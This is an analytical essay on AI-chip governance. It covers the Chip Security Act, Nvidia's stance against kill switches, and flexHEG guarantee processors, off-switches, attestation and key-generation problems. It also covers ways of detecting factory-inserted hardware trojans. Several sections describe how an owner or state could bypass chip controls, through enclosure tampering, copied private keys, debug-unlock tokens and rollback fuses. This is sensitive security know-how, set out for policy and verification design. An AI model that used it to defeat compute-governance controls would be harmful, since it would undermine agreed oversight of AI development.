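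A Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over backdoor risks in its H20 chips about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume H20 sales to China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that anyone could control its chips remotely. The regulator's suspicion had some public basis. In May, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

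In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied to such proposals in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should never have them. He compared a kill switch in a chip to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them.

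Reber's test is whether the user stays in control, which a binding commitment is meant to prevent. However, a state that locks its own chips would get the same lock on its rival's chips, whereas the car's buyer gets nothing in return for the dealer's remote control.

### What the Chip Security Act would do

Much of the industry's opposition is to the Chip Security Act, a bill that US lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips have a way to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

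Inspectors could visit the data centre, or a reliable company could attest that it can account for all its chips. A chip could also answer a signal from a server at a known location. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner without copying the chip's key to a device nearer the server.

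The Act concerns the location of chips and puts one government in charge. No other state would hold a key or have a vote, and the Secretary could waive the requirements under certain conditions. Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, or to require a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. This wording only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require such controls, and does not ban them.

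On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill includes the Chip Security Act, though the Act's details may differ from Huizenga's version. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

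The industry has questioned whether the technology works. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026). He said the group, whose members include Nvidia, could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

Foster, who cosponsors the Act, gave a different account in an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November. He said when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

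A claim from one lawmaker who supports the bill is weak evidence, but other evidence supports it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100 chips. Nvidia also told Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, could indicate which country a chip was in.

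Location checks therefore seem better described as untested than as infeasible. Trade associations want proof that the checks work at global scale but oppose the deployment that could provide it. Successful location checks would still be little evidence that joint control can work, because a location check needs only an accurate response from the chip, while a flexHEG that enforces rules has to stop the chip's owner from running a job.

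### A target for attackers

Reber called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so an attacker who learned to trigger a shared switch could do enormous damage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that American agencies and their allies use the same chips as everyone else. A flaw in a tracking mechanism could reveal where their most sensitive computers are, and older chips might keep the flaw as long as they were in use.

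Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted calls and data but attached a protected copy of the key to each transmission so that investigators could decrypt it. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users block the government's access. The chip checked the attached copy with a number that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake copies until one passed. The Center describes this as unauthorised access through the backdoor, but Clipper is better evidence that owners can escape a built-in control than that hackers will take it over.

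A Greek case supports Nvidia's point more directly. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to eavesdrop on about a hundred people, including the prime minister. The manufacturer had built those functions for lawful investigations.

Supporters of joint control can reply that an attacker would have to steal several governments' keys to install a malicious ruleset. That is an improvement on a switch that one company or agency controls. But joint control doesn't help if the flaw is in the code that checks the signatures, as the frozen Parity wallets showed. Two federal agencies each held half of every Clipper chip's key, and that did not prevent Blaze's attack.

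Expiring licences also let an attacker stop chips without stealing any keys. If the attacker keeps the signing computers offline for longer than a licence lasts, every chip that depends on them will stop. The outage would have to last months with three-month licences, but a day or two could be enough with the daily licences in one off-switch design.

A system that only proves what chips have run avoids this danger because it has no command to stop them. Attackers might still forge its records or use it to steal secrets. But these risks should be compared with those of today's chips, which already have central points of failure because chipmakers hold firmware-signing keys that would be valuable to an attacker.

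### Power over every user

A control channel can also do harm when its lawful holder uses it. A government that can refuse a licence can ask a foreign hospital system, bank or ministry for something in return for granting it, and may never need to refuse. The request becomes harder to resist as the user comes to depend on the chips. Sastry and colleagues warned about this when they proposed a shared start switch, because everyone with a veto over large training runs would gain enormous power.

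Objectors also fear that governments will extend a limited control once it exists. The history of the Chip Security Act gives them some support. The Center reports that the 2025 Senate version would have made two departments study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could include a kill switch. Huizenga's 2026 text includes the disclaimer about kill switches, which is a concession to objectors, but it still lets the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms after further study. Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. His plan gives companies a reason to suspect that location checks are a first step towards operating licences.

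Sharing the keys spreads this power without removing it. Each government with a veto can demand concessions in exchange for its signature, and a quorum gives little protection to users who have no vote.

Guaranteed minimum permissions might keep a hospital's diagnostic software running whatever the governments decided. They would do much less for a laboratory whose work exceeded the minimum, so the keyholders would keep most of their power over AI developers.

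Chips that only prove what they have run would give governments less power than chips that can be controlled from outside. A government could still demand the proof and punish anyone who refused to supply it, but it would have to act through courts, sanctions or police, and it would have less reach abroad than at home.

### Buyers who can choose another supplier

Neuffer warned that rushing unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The Center expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. It also thinks the extra components and processing would slow the chips slightly, which would matter at the scale of frontier AI.

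Six companies told Congress the opposite in a June 2026 letter. They argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals, larger transactions and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both sides are forecasting, and both have commercial interests in the outcome. Both could also be right, since a buyer that struggles to get an export licence might welcome a tracker, while one that already has access to the chips gains nothing from it.

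The H20 dispute shows that talk of tracking chips can provoke a large customer before any law requires trackers. It doesn't show how many sales a chipmaker would lose by adding one, because Beijing has other reasons to favour Chinese chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

Losing buyers would weaken a binding commitment as well as hurt sales. If a fifth of the world's new AI computing moved to chips without guarantee processors, the agreement would not cover that fifth. A joint scheme, unlike a US export rule, could include the rival manufacturers. If American and Chinese chips carried the same controls, a buyer could not escape them by changing supplier, and China would have a say in the rules. But both countries' manufacturers would have to adopt the controls at about the same time, since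 whoever went first would bear the loss of trust alone.

### Computing that a state cannot let others stop

Governments have a more basic objection than companies do. If a country's hospitals, power grids and armed forces depend on AI chips, a foreign government that can shut down those chips can threaten the state. It would be most tempted to do so in a war or a crisis, when losing the chips would do the most harm. A promise not to abuse this control would be hard to believe at that moment, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

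The United States has not offered to accept such a risk. Huizenga's text would have the US government verify the location of chips abroad but would not require anyone to do so at home. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but it gives other states no reason to think the United States would let foreigners control its data centres.

A state could insist that no shutdown take effect without its own signature, but then the controls would no longer bind it. Guaranteed minimum permissions would protect ordinary services, but few governments would accept any foreign limit on computers they need to fight a war. If military data centres were exempt, a state could use them to train the models that the agreement forbids.

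Proof-only chips address a state's fear of a shutdown much better than chips that outsiders can control. The state keeps physical and technical control of its computing, and the worst a rival can do through the chip is learn too much. Cryptography can limit what a proof reveals, but an externally controlled shutdown would harm a state that needs its computers, however the chip is designed.

### Proving that there is no hidden switch

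A chipmaker that opposes outside control still has to convince customers that its chips aren't subject to it. Nvidia's denials do little to convince them, because a company that had installed a secret switch would deny it too. A buyer who saw a 10% chance of a switch before the denial has no reason to change that estimate afterwards.

Suppose that a data centre would gain an amount *G* by choosing American chips over the next best ones, and would lose *D* if someone shut them down. If *q* is the chance that this happens, the purchase makes sense only when

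*G* > *q* × *D*.

If the gain is $10 million and the loss is $200 million, the buyer will refuse when *q* is above 5%. A seller that is honest but can't prove it can therefore lose a sale that would have benefited both sides.

Reber promised that Nvidia's chips would never have backdoors or kill switches. Nvidia can't guarantee that, because Congress could require a switch in future chips, and a government could try to make the company add one to existing chips through a signed firmware update. Each proposal for such a requirement makes the promise less believable, as the Chinese regulator's statement showed.

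An open design would let buyers look for a switch, but they would also need to know that the chips they received matched the design. If a chip accepted new firmware only when both the manufacturer and the buyer's government had signed it, Washington could not add a switch later by pressuring Nvidia alone. The signatures would not protect the buyer from a switch built into the silicon at the factory.

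## Whether a chip can hold its owner to a promise

Buyers of AI chips worry that someone else could control the chips, while parties to an agreement worry that the owner could escape control. Requiring signatures from several governments binds a chip only if its owner can't remove or bypass the part that checks the signatures, even though the owner keeps the chip in its own building.

Most work on chip security has aimed to protect users' secrets from other people. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that in AI governance the user is the possible attacker. A government could spend years studying thousands of its own chips in its own laboratories, while a thief may have a stolen device for only a few days.

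### Secret cheating and open defiance

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to avoid detection, from overt adversaries, who break them openly and accept the consequences. The same government can be either, depending on whether it still wants to appear to comply.

Companies that evade domestic rules usually do so in secret, and the risk of whistleblowers limits how many staff they can involve. Even so, dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the changes that let its cars cheat emissions tests. A state cheating in secret might use hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned a treaty could have thousands work on breaking its chips.

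Suppose state A has 100,000 governed chips and has agreed with B and C to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations until the end of the year. In April, A wants to prove what it ran from January to March. Its guarantee processors have signed records of that work, and B and C need to know that nobody has altered the processors or copied their keys. Seals that show tampering are enough for this purpose, because B and C can accept the records from chips whose enclosures are intact and reject those from chips whose enclosures A has opened.

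A's promise about the rest of the year needs more protection. Suppose that in May, A announces it is leaving the agreement and cuts the enclosures open on camera. B and C learn nothing new from the broken seals, and A still has 100,000 working chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. To bind A, each chip would have to disable itself before A could disconnect the guarantee processor. A could still leave, but it would lose chips worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices.

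The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) adopts this higher standard. It requires that nobody be able to bypass the checks, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device.

Many secure devices erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. This protects secrets, but a chip can still do arithmetic without its keys. A designer could encrypt something the chip needs, such as its firmware, with a key derived from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. But Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could make every disabled chip usable again. They therefore also consider having the device physically damage the chip by discharging a capacitor into it, triggering one-way fuses throughout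 it, or igniting a thin reactive layer on its surface.

### Using the firmware already on the chip

The quickest way to add a lock is a firmware update signed by the chipmaker. The update could stop existing chips from running without a current licence, and the licence issuer could demand evidence about recent work before renewing it.

This lock would be only as secure as the chip it ran on. Someone with physical access can sometimes make secure boot accept firmware that has no valid signature. Designers can reduce this risk by repeating the signature check, but some devices lack that protection. Auditors would also struggle to confirm what firmware does inside a proprietary chip.

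With the right hardware support, ordinary software can provide evidence of what a chip ran, but it can't secure a promise about the future because it can't stop the owner from running something else.

Ansari also considers adapting the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. This is the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging. Ansari would use them to regulate cooperative domestic companies and would prefer enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

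### A guarded processor beside the chip

A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so rivals can inspect it more easily. Petrie and Aarne would put it on the only path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip, which they call an interlock. Any work the owner gives the chip would then have to pass through the processor. The processor could also repeat a random sample of the calculations, instead of relying on the AI chip's reports of them. For this, they would like it to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 parallel units that do the arithmetic in Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

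Some favour building the interlock into the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Firms other than Nvidia can make these cards, and Amazon already fits its own in Nvidia's racks. Encrypting the traffic that passes through the card would take computation equal to about 0.5% of an H100's capacity, compared with about 3% for the faster links between neighbouring chips and 11% for traffic to and from memory.

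The network card is the cheapest place to put a guarantee processor, but it is also where the processor can observe the least. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 chips exchange data over separate links that bypass the network cards. To follow that work, a guarantee processor on the card would have to read the chips' memory, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify what it reads.

The manufacturer could also hide a flaw in the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Rival blocs could supply one each, but two colluding blocs could outvote the third.

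The secure enclosure keeps the owner's tools away from all these parts. In one design, a mesh of fine conductors runs through the walls and sensors monitor its electrical properties. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they travel. A battery has to keep the sensors running at all times, including during shipping, or the owner could unplug the device and open it undetected.

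Cooling makes this harder because one Blackwell B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings in the wall, which weaken it. A liquid coolant could instead circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat through the wall.

Sealing chips in a rack also makes them hard to repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware faults. If 300 of the stops came from such faults, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about nine faults a year at the same rate. Some might need only a restart, but nobody could open the rack to fix the others. Designers could include spare chips in each rack or make the enclosures smaller, though smaller enclosures take longer to develop because they have to fit each type of chip closely.

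Adding these parts to existing chips avoids waiting for a new chip design. But an owner can separate an added part from the chip more easily than one built into the same piece of silicon, and a state could divert some chips before anyone fits the parts.

### Ten thousand small locks

Petrie's embedded off-switch consists of thousands of licence-checking circuits inside the AI chip, each of which controls a small but essential operation. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

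With thousands of locks on each chip, an attacker has to succeed thousands of times without damaging the circuits next to them, whereas in most computer security one success is enough. If a chip has 10,000 locks and each needs a separate physical alteration that works 99.9% of the time, the chance of unlocking all of them is about 0.005%. At 99.99%, the chance rises to 37%, so the protection depends heavily on how reliable the attacker's tools are.

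Adding more security circuits to a chip doesn't help if one flaw defeats them all, such as a mistake in their shared design or a way to forge the signatures on licences. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography and would keep working even if someone learned to forge signatures. Each circuit of this type would hold 10,000 secret bits, and every licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random by the circuit. An attacker who had recorded a hundred licences would know at most half the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 needed for the next licence. At one attempt per second, that would take about a year.

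Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the protections used in smartcards and payment terminals. Some of these stop an attacker from working out a secret key by measuring power use, but they matter less here because Petrie's main design stores only a public key. Protection against sudden voltage changes still matters. But even circuits five times larger would use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors, so the chip seems to have room for the extra protection.

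A more basic limitation is that the off-switch can't detect what the chip is computing. It can stop a chip that has no licence, but a licensed chip can train a forbidden model until the licence expires. To enforce a limit on training runs, the licence issuers would need some other way to learn what the chip had been doing.

A guarantee processor could provide that information, and the off-switches would make it harder for an owner to benefit from removing it. In the main off-switch design, though, each chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to obtain new licences, so a one-way link that carries licences in would not be enough. Operators who isolate their data centres from outside networks may fear that the outgoing data could conceal stolen secrets.

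### What existing secure hardware can withstand

The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates devices that store and use cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating, level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. The manufacturers say little about how the defences work, which makes the devices harder to attack. A flexHEG could not rely on such secrecy, because rival states would have to inspect the design before they trusted it.

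Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, about three times what an H100 cost in 2025. The unlocked chips would need about ten months to complete 10²⁶ operations. Such a project might not be worthwhile for a criminal group or a company, but a major state could afford it.

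Physical work on thousands of devices is plausible. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. But rebuilding a card is much easier than altering circuits inside a chip, so these reports are only weak evidence that a state could unlock chips on the same scale.

Some rules would also fail after far fewer attacks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if an agreement limits how many chips may work together, a few compromised devices could pass data between clusters that are supposed to be separate. An owner might then combine thousands of chips without tampering with most of them.

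A report from an August 2024 workshop found that nobody had extensively tested existing protections against tampering on the powerful chips used to train AI. Much of the research concerns smartcards and other small, low-power devices. The tools for examining and altering chips are also becoming cheaper, although the shrinking circuits in new chips are harder to alter. Replacing chips regularly helps the defender, because attackers have to start again every few years if each new generation fixes the known flaws.

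Confidential computing is closer to everyday use. It relies on trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that protect code and data even from whoever operates the machine. In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version for AI chips worked only within a single server, and the company did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. That year, researchers published physical attacks that defeated commercial trusted execution environments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still described most confidential computing as tied to general-purpose processors.

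Flashbots, a research organisation that uses this technology, has responded with a protocol that combines evidence from the chipmaker with evidence from the data centre's operator. Intel has announced its own measure against physical attacks. The Flashbots protocol can reassure a customer who trusts the operator but does not trust everyone with access to the machine. It would do little to reassure a rival state, because in an international agreement the operator is often the party under suspicion.

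AI companies have their own reasons to want stronger hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect a model even under physical attack. The standard has to be stricter in one respect than one for a training limit, because a thief might need to break only one chip to steal a model. But a company that wants to protect its own models can also add guards and cameras. These may not help enforce a binding commitment, because the company might control the guards and want the protection to fail.

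### Costs and delays

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate cost increases of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if political or company leaders strongly supported the scheme. For a $10 billion data centre, that means $100–200 million, $500 million or $2 billion. The area that off-switches take up would cost well under the lowest figure. The cost of enclosures is harder to predict because it depends on repairs and false alarms.

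If each of 100,000 chips has a 0.1% chance per year of disabling itself by mistake, the owner will lose about a hundred chips a year, worth roughly $3 million. That is a small loss for a data centre of this size, although each false alarm could also interrupt a training run. But a fault that set off many sensors at once, such as a cooling failure, could destroy much of the data centre. Designers would have to make the sensors sensitive enough to detect an attack without reacting to an accident like this.

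Estimates of how long the technology would take vary with the security required. Some of the estimates below come from *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post that estimates timelines from early 2026.

| Approach | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controls through firmware | Months | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* |
| Tamper-evident enclosure ready to fit to existing chips | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
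| First flexHEG deployment, if it proves easy to fit | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Hardware built into new chips, until older chips drop out of frontier development | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Hardware that can withstand states, widely deployed | 6–12 years | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* |

The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of two periods. Chipmakers might need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, according to Epoch AI. If a manufacturer began work in January 2027, the process would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, so that they would be part of the data centres companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030.

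Epoch AI's estimate depends on rapid growth. The total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips made before the change would supply about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and a twenty-sixth after 3.9 years. If growth slowed, their share would shrink more slowly.

Even then, the old chips would still work, no matter how many faster ones exist elsewhere. A rule meant to keep states from overtaking each other might not need to cover them, but a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would. Governments would have to find the chips and then retrofit, monitor or scrap them.

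### The missed target for prototypes

The 2024 memo set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Its target for every component was at least level 7 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. Level 7 normally means a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited proposals to demonstrate that the technology was feasible. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from the fund and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024, and an early prototype was successfully demonstrated the same month. Progress then appears to have stalled. The post reports no active flexHEG projects and attributes this to high costs and the lack of an obvious source of revenue.

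Early demonstrations fell well short of the memo's standard. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, which could help show what the chip is doing but would not stop its owner from opening it. In April 2026, Ansari gave flexHEGs and off-switches the grade for technologies that lack working prototypes. On this public evidence, the memo's target was missed. Secret work may be further ahead, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced defences.

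Nobody has funded these designs on the scale their supporters proposed, so the shortfall doesn't show that they are unworkable. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside group would need between $10 million and $100 million to develop a working flexHEG for leading chips, with a tamper-evident enclosure. The think tank IFP has called for a dedicated research programme with public backing. Tamper Sec, a start-up, is developing physical defences that can be added to existing servers, and another start-up, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when tampered with.

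*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives about even odds that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030. It puts the chance at perhaps 15% without government demand or coordination between allies, though it says these figures rest largely on intuition. It suggests starting with firmware, then adding tamper-evident enclosures, and moving to tamper-proof hardware later. For several years, then, the strongest protection might be an enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it, which would help only if the owner let others examine it.

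## What an outsider can check

An intact seal reassures a rival only about what has happened since someone closed it. The design might already have contained a hidden switch, or the factory might have kept a copy of the chip's key. Suppose that state B wants to rely on a promise that state A has built into its chips. B has six conditions to confirm:

| Condition | Evidence B could get | What B must still trust |
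|---|---|---|
| The design has no hidden control | A published design and a joint review | That the reviewers missed nothing |
| The factory made the chips to that design | Inspectors in the factory, images of randomly chosen chips | That images can reveal a change, and that the other chips are the same |
| Nobody has a secret copy of a private key | Witnesses to the making of the key | At least one of the people or devices involved |
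| The chip accepts only the declared keys, and its maker has no overriding key | Published start-up code, a signed report of the chip's settings | That the chip matches its design |
| The declared rules are running and old ones can't return | A fresh attestation | The chip's key and whoever vouched for it |
| The scheme covers enough of the world's computing | Sales records, registers, satellite images, spies | That few chips are missing from the records |

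A single failure can make the other checks useless. If A has a copy of a chip's private key, A can use an ordinary computer to sign statements in the chip's name, however carefully B has reviewed the design.

### One attestation, from chip to verifier

The nearest working example is Nvidia's H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studied it by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on each chip, and only one small security processor can read it. The chip signs its attestations with a separate attestation key, which it derives from the identities built into the silicon.

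To request an attestation, B sends the chip a nonce, a random number B has never used before. The chip hashes its firmware and settings, then signs the hashes together with the nonce. Without the nonce, A could send back an attestation it had recorded last month, when the chip was still running the agreed rules. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried replaying an old attestation on an emulated security chip, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier also detected when the emulated chip's measurements had changed.

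B next has to decide whether the signature came from a real H100. The chip supplies a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement that a particular public key is genuine. The chain starts with the attestation key and ends with Nvidia's root certificate. If all the signatures are valid, B compares the hashes with those of the firmware it expects.

B has to trust Nvidia at several points in this process. The company could have kept a copy of the device key. It could also certify a key that exists only on an office computer, and that computer could then attest to anything. Nvidia also designed the circuits and wrote the firmware that take the measurements, and most of that firmware is closed, so B can't tell what it does. Sokolov concludes that attestation moves the need for trust to the hardware vendor instead of removing it.

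Gu and colleagues could not determine for certain which of two processors on the chip produces the report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They point out that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts Nvidia, but a rival state would want to know which one it is.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips protect more of the system but require trust in Intel as well as Nvidia. In the set-up that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the links between AI chips are also encrypted, and the verifier checks a report from the server's Intel processor as well as Nvidia's report. Neither report shows B where the machine is, a problem that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to address.

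### What the maker's keys can do

The certificate-signing key matters most if A can give orders to the chipmaker. Suppose A has 1,000 chips that should be running version 8 of a ruleset. The maker could generate 1,000 key pairs on an office computer and certify them as belonging to chips. That computer could then answer B's requests with attestations that pass B's checks, while the real chips run whatever A likes.

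*Device Attestation*, from the security-chip design project OpenTitan, explains that a chip can sign its own certificate and the verifier can look up its public key in a trustworthy register of devices. Rival blocs could keep such a register together. Their inspectors would record each chip's public key at the factory, and the verifier would reject any key that wasn't in the register. The maker could no longer invent chips after the inspection, but it could still copy a real chip's private key before the inspectors arrived.

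A maker that can sign firmware has more direct power. The H100 accepts firmware that Nvidia has signed, so no agreement among other parties could bind Nvidia, or a government that controlled it. Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, divides this power between the chip's manufacturer and its owner. Both must approve new firmware under the specification by CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group that develops open hardware. Under CHIPS Alliance's *ROM spec*, each has its own fuses, which store a hash of its public keys.

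For a binding commitment, the owner's fuses could instead store a hash of the approvers' keys. The maker could then not impose an update, but it could still block one by refusing to sign it, so the approvers might want to take over the maker's fuses as well.

B also has to look for ways around the signature check. The factory steps in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* include programming a token that unlocks the chip for debugging. Another Caliptra document from CHIPS Alliance lists a single fuse that turns off the check that blocks older firmware. Engineers have ordinary uses for both, but either could let A escape its commitment. Because the design is public, B can learn of both and insist that every attestation include their settings.

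Even a perfect attestation describes a chip at only one moment. Its owner could switch the chip off the next day and tamper with it in a laboratory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device log when it is on and off, and that owners explain any gaps to inspectors.

### Why nobody can prove that a key has no copy

Copying a private key does not change the original, and the chip produces the same signatures either way, so B cannot detect a copy by testing the chip. B might learn of a copy if someone used it carelessly, for example to sign two contradictory records. But a state with a secret copy would probably save it for a moment when it mattered, so years without a forgery would be weak evidence that no copy exists.

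The evidence therefore has to come from when the key is made. The approvers can use distributed key generation or a witnessed ceremony for their few keys. But a chip factory needs a separate key for each of perhaps millions of chips, and nobody can hold a ceremony for every one.

In Caliptra's factory process, a testing machine starts a sequence that stores a secret in the chip's fuses. The chip derives its identity from that secret and requests a certificate, which the maker's signing device issues. CHIPS Alliance calls security at this stage critical, because an eavesdropper could steal the secrets, but leaves it outside the specification. An outsider therefore can't tell from Caliptra's design whether a chip's secrets were protected in the factory.

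Generating each chip's secret internally from physical noise would help, because no factory machine would ever handle it. B would then have to trust the noise source, since a rigged generator could let A predict the secret. To reduce this risk, each bloc could supply a random number through its own sealed device, and the chip would hash these numbers together with the one it generated. Anyone reconstructing the secret would then need all of the numbers.

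The owner could also extract the key later by opening the chip. Caliptra's specification does not cover attacks of this kind, so the enclosure and its tamper response would have to protect against them.

### What reviewers can learn from an open design

Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security designs to be a poor starting point because their makers are in a hurry and customers can seldom judge how secure a chip is. Aarne and Petrie prefer non-profit, open projects and name OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 as promising examples. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers used computer-checked proofs to show that its code follows its specification. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

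Caliptra shows that large companies will adopt an open design. AMD, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own chips, and Nvidia has contributed to the specification. The design takes up only about a quarter of a square millimetre. However, just the logic and firmware are open, and the specification does not cover how each manufacturer turns the logic into physical circuits.

Reviewers can also read a weakness without recognising it. Dual_EC_DRBG, a public US standard for generating random numbers, did not explain how two of its constants were chosen. Whoever chose them could have done so in a way that gave them a secret number for predicting the output. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency did this. Researchers could show from the published design that such a secret was possible, but not whether anyone had it.

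Aarne and Petrie cite this case and conclude that the parties should justify every design choice to one another, or design the device together from the start. They think joint design matters most for the secure enclosure, since engineers have no equivalent of seL4's proofs for a physical barrier.

### Comparing a chip with its design

A factory could add or replace a few circuits in a design that every government had approved. The most direct check is to take a finished chip apart. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this check on four real chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. One team arranged for each chip to differ from its design file in ten places. The other removed the silicon from the back of the chip, photographed the lowest layer of circuits with an electron microscope, and had software compare the design with each logic cell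 (a small standard circuit, such as one that inverts a signal).

| Manufacturing generation | Changes found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

These are strong results for a search that covered 3.4 million cells, though it examined only 1–2 square millimetres per chip. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about nine hours to image a block the size of Caliptra and three and a half years to image an 814-square-millimetre H100. The H100's circuits are also much finer than those on any chip tested. Imaging is therefore far better suited to a small guarantee processor than to the AI chip beside it, especially if the processor is made with an older manufacturing process.

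CASA, Ruhr University Bochum's security research centre, expected specialised microscopes and clean rooms to improve detection (*Detecting manipulations in microchips*), but better equipment turned out to be only part of the solution. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original photographs with a better method and caught every original change. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same from the back of the chip and do different things, with five such pairs on the 28 nm chip and one each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. Typically, one cell does the opposite of the other.

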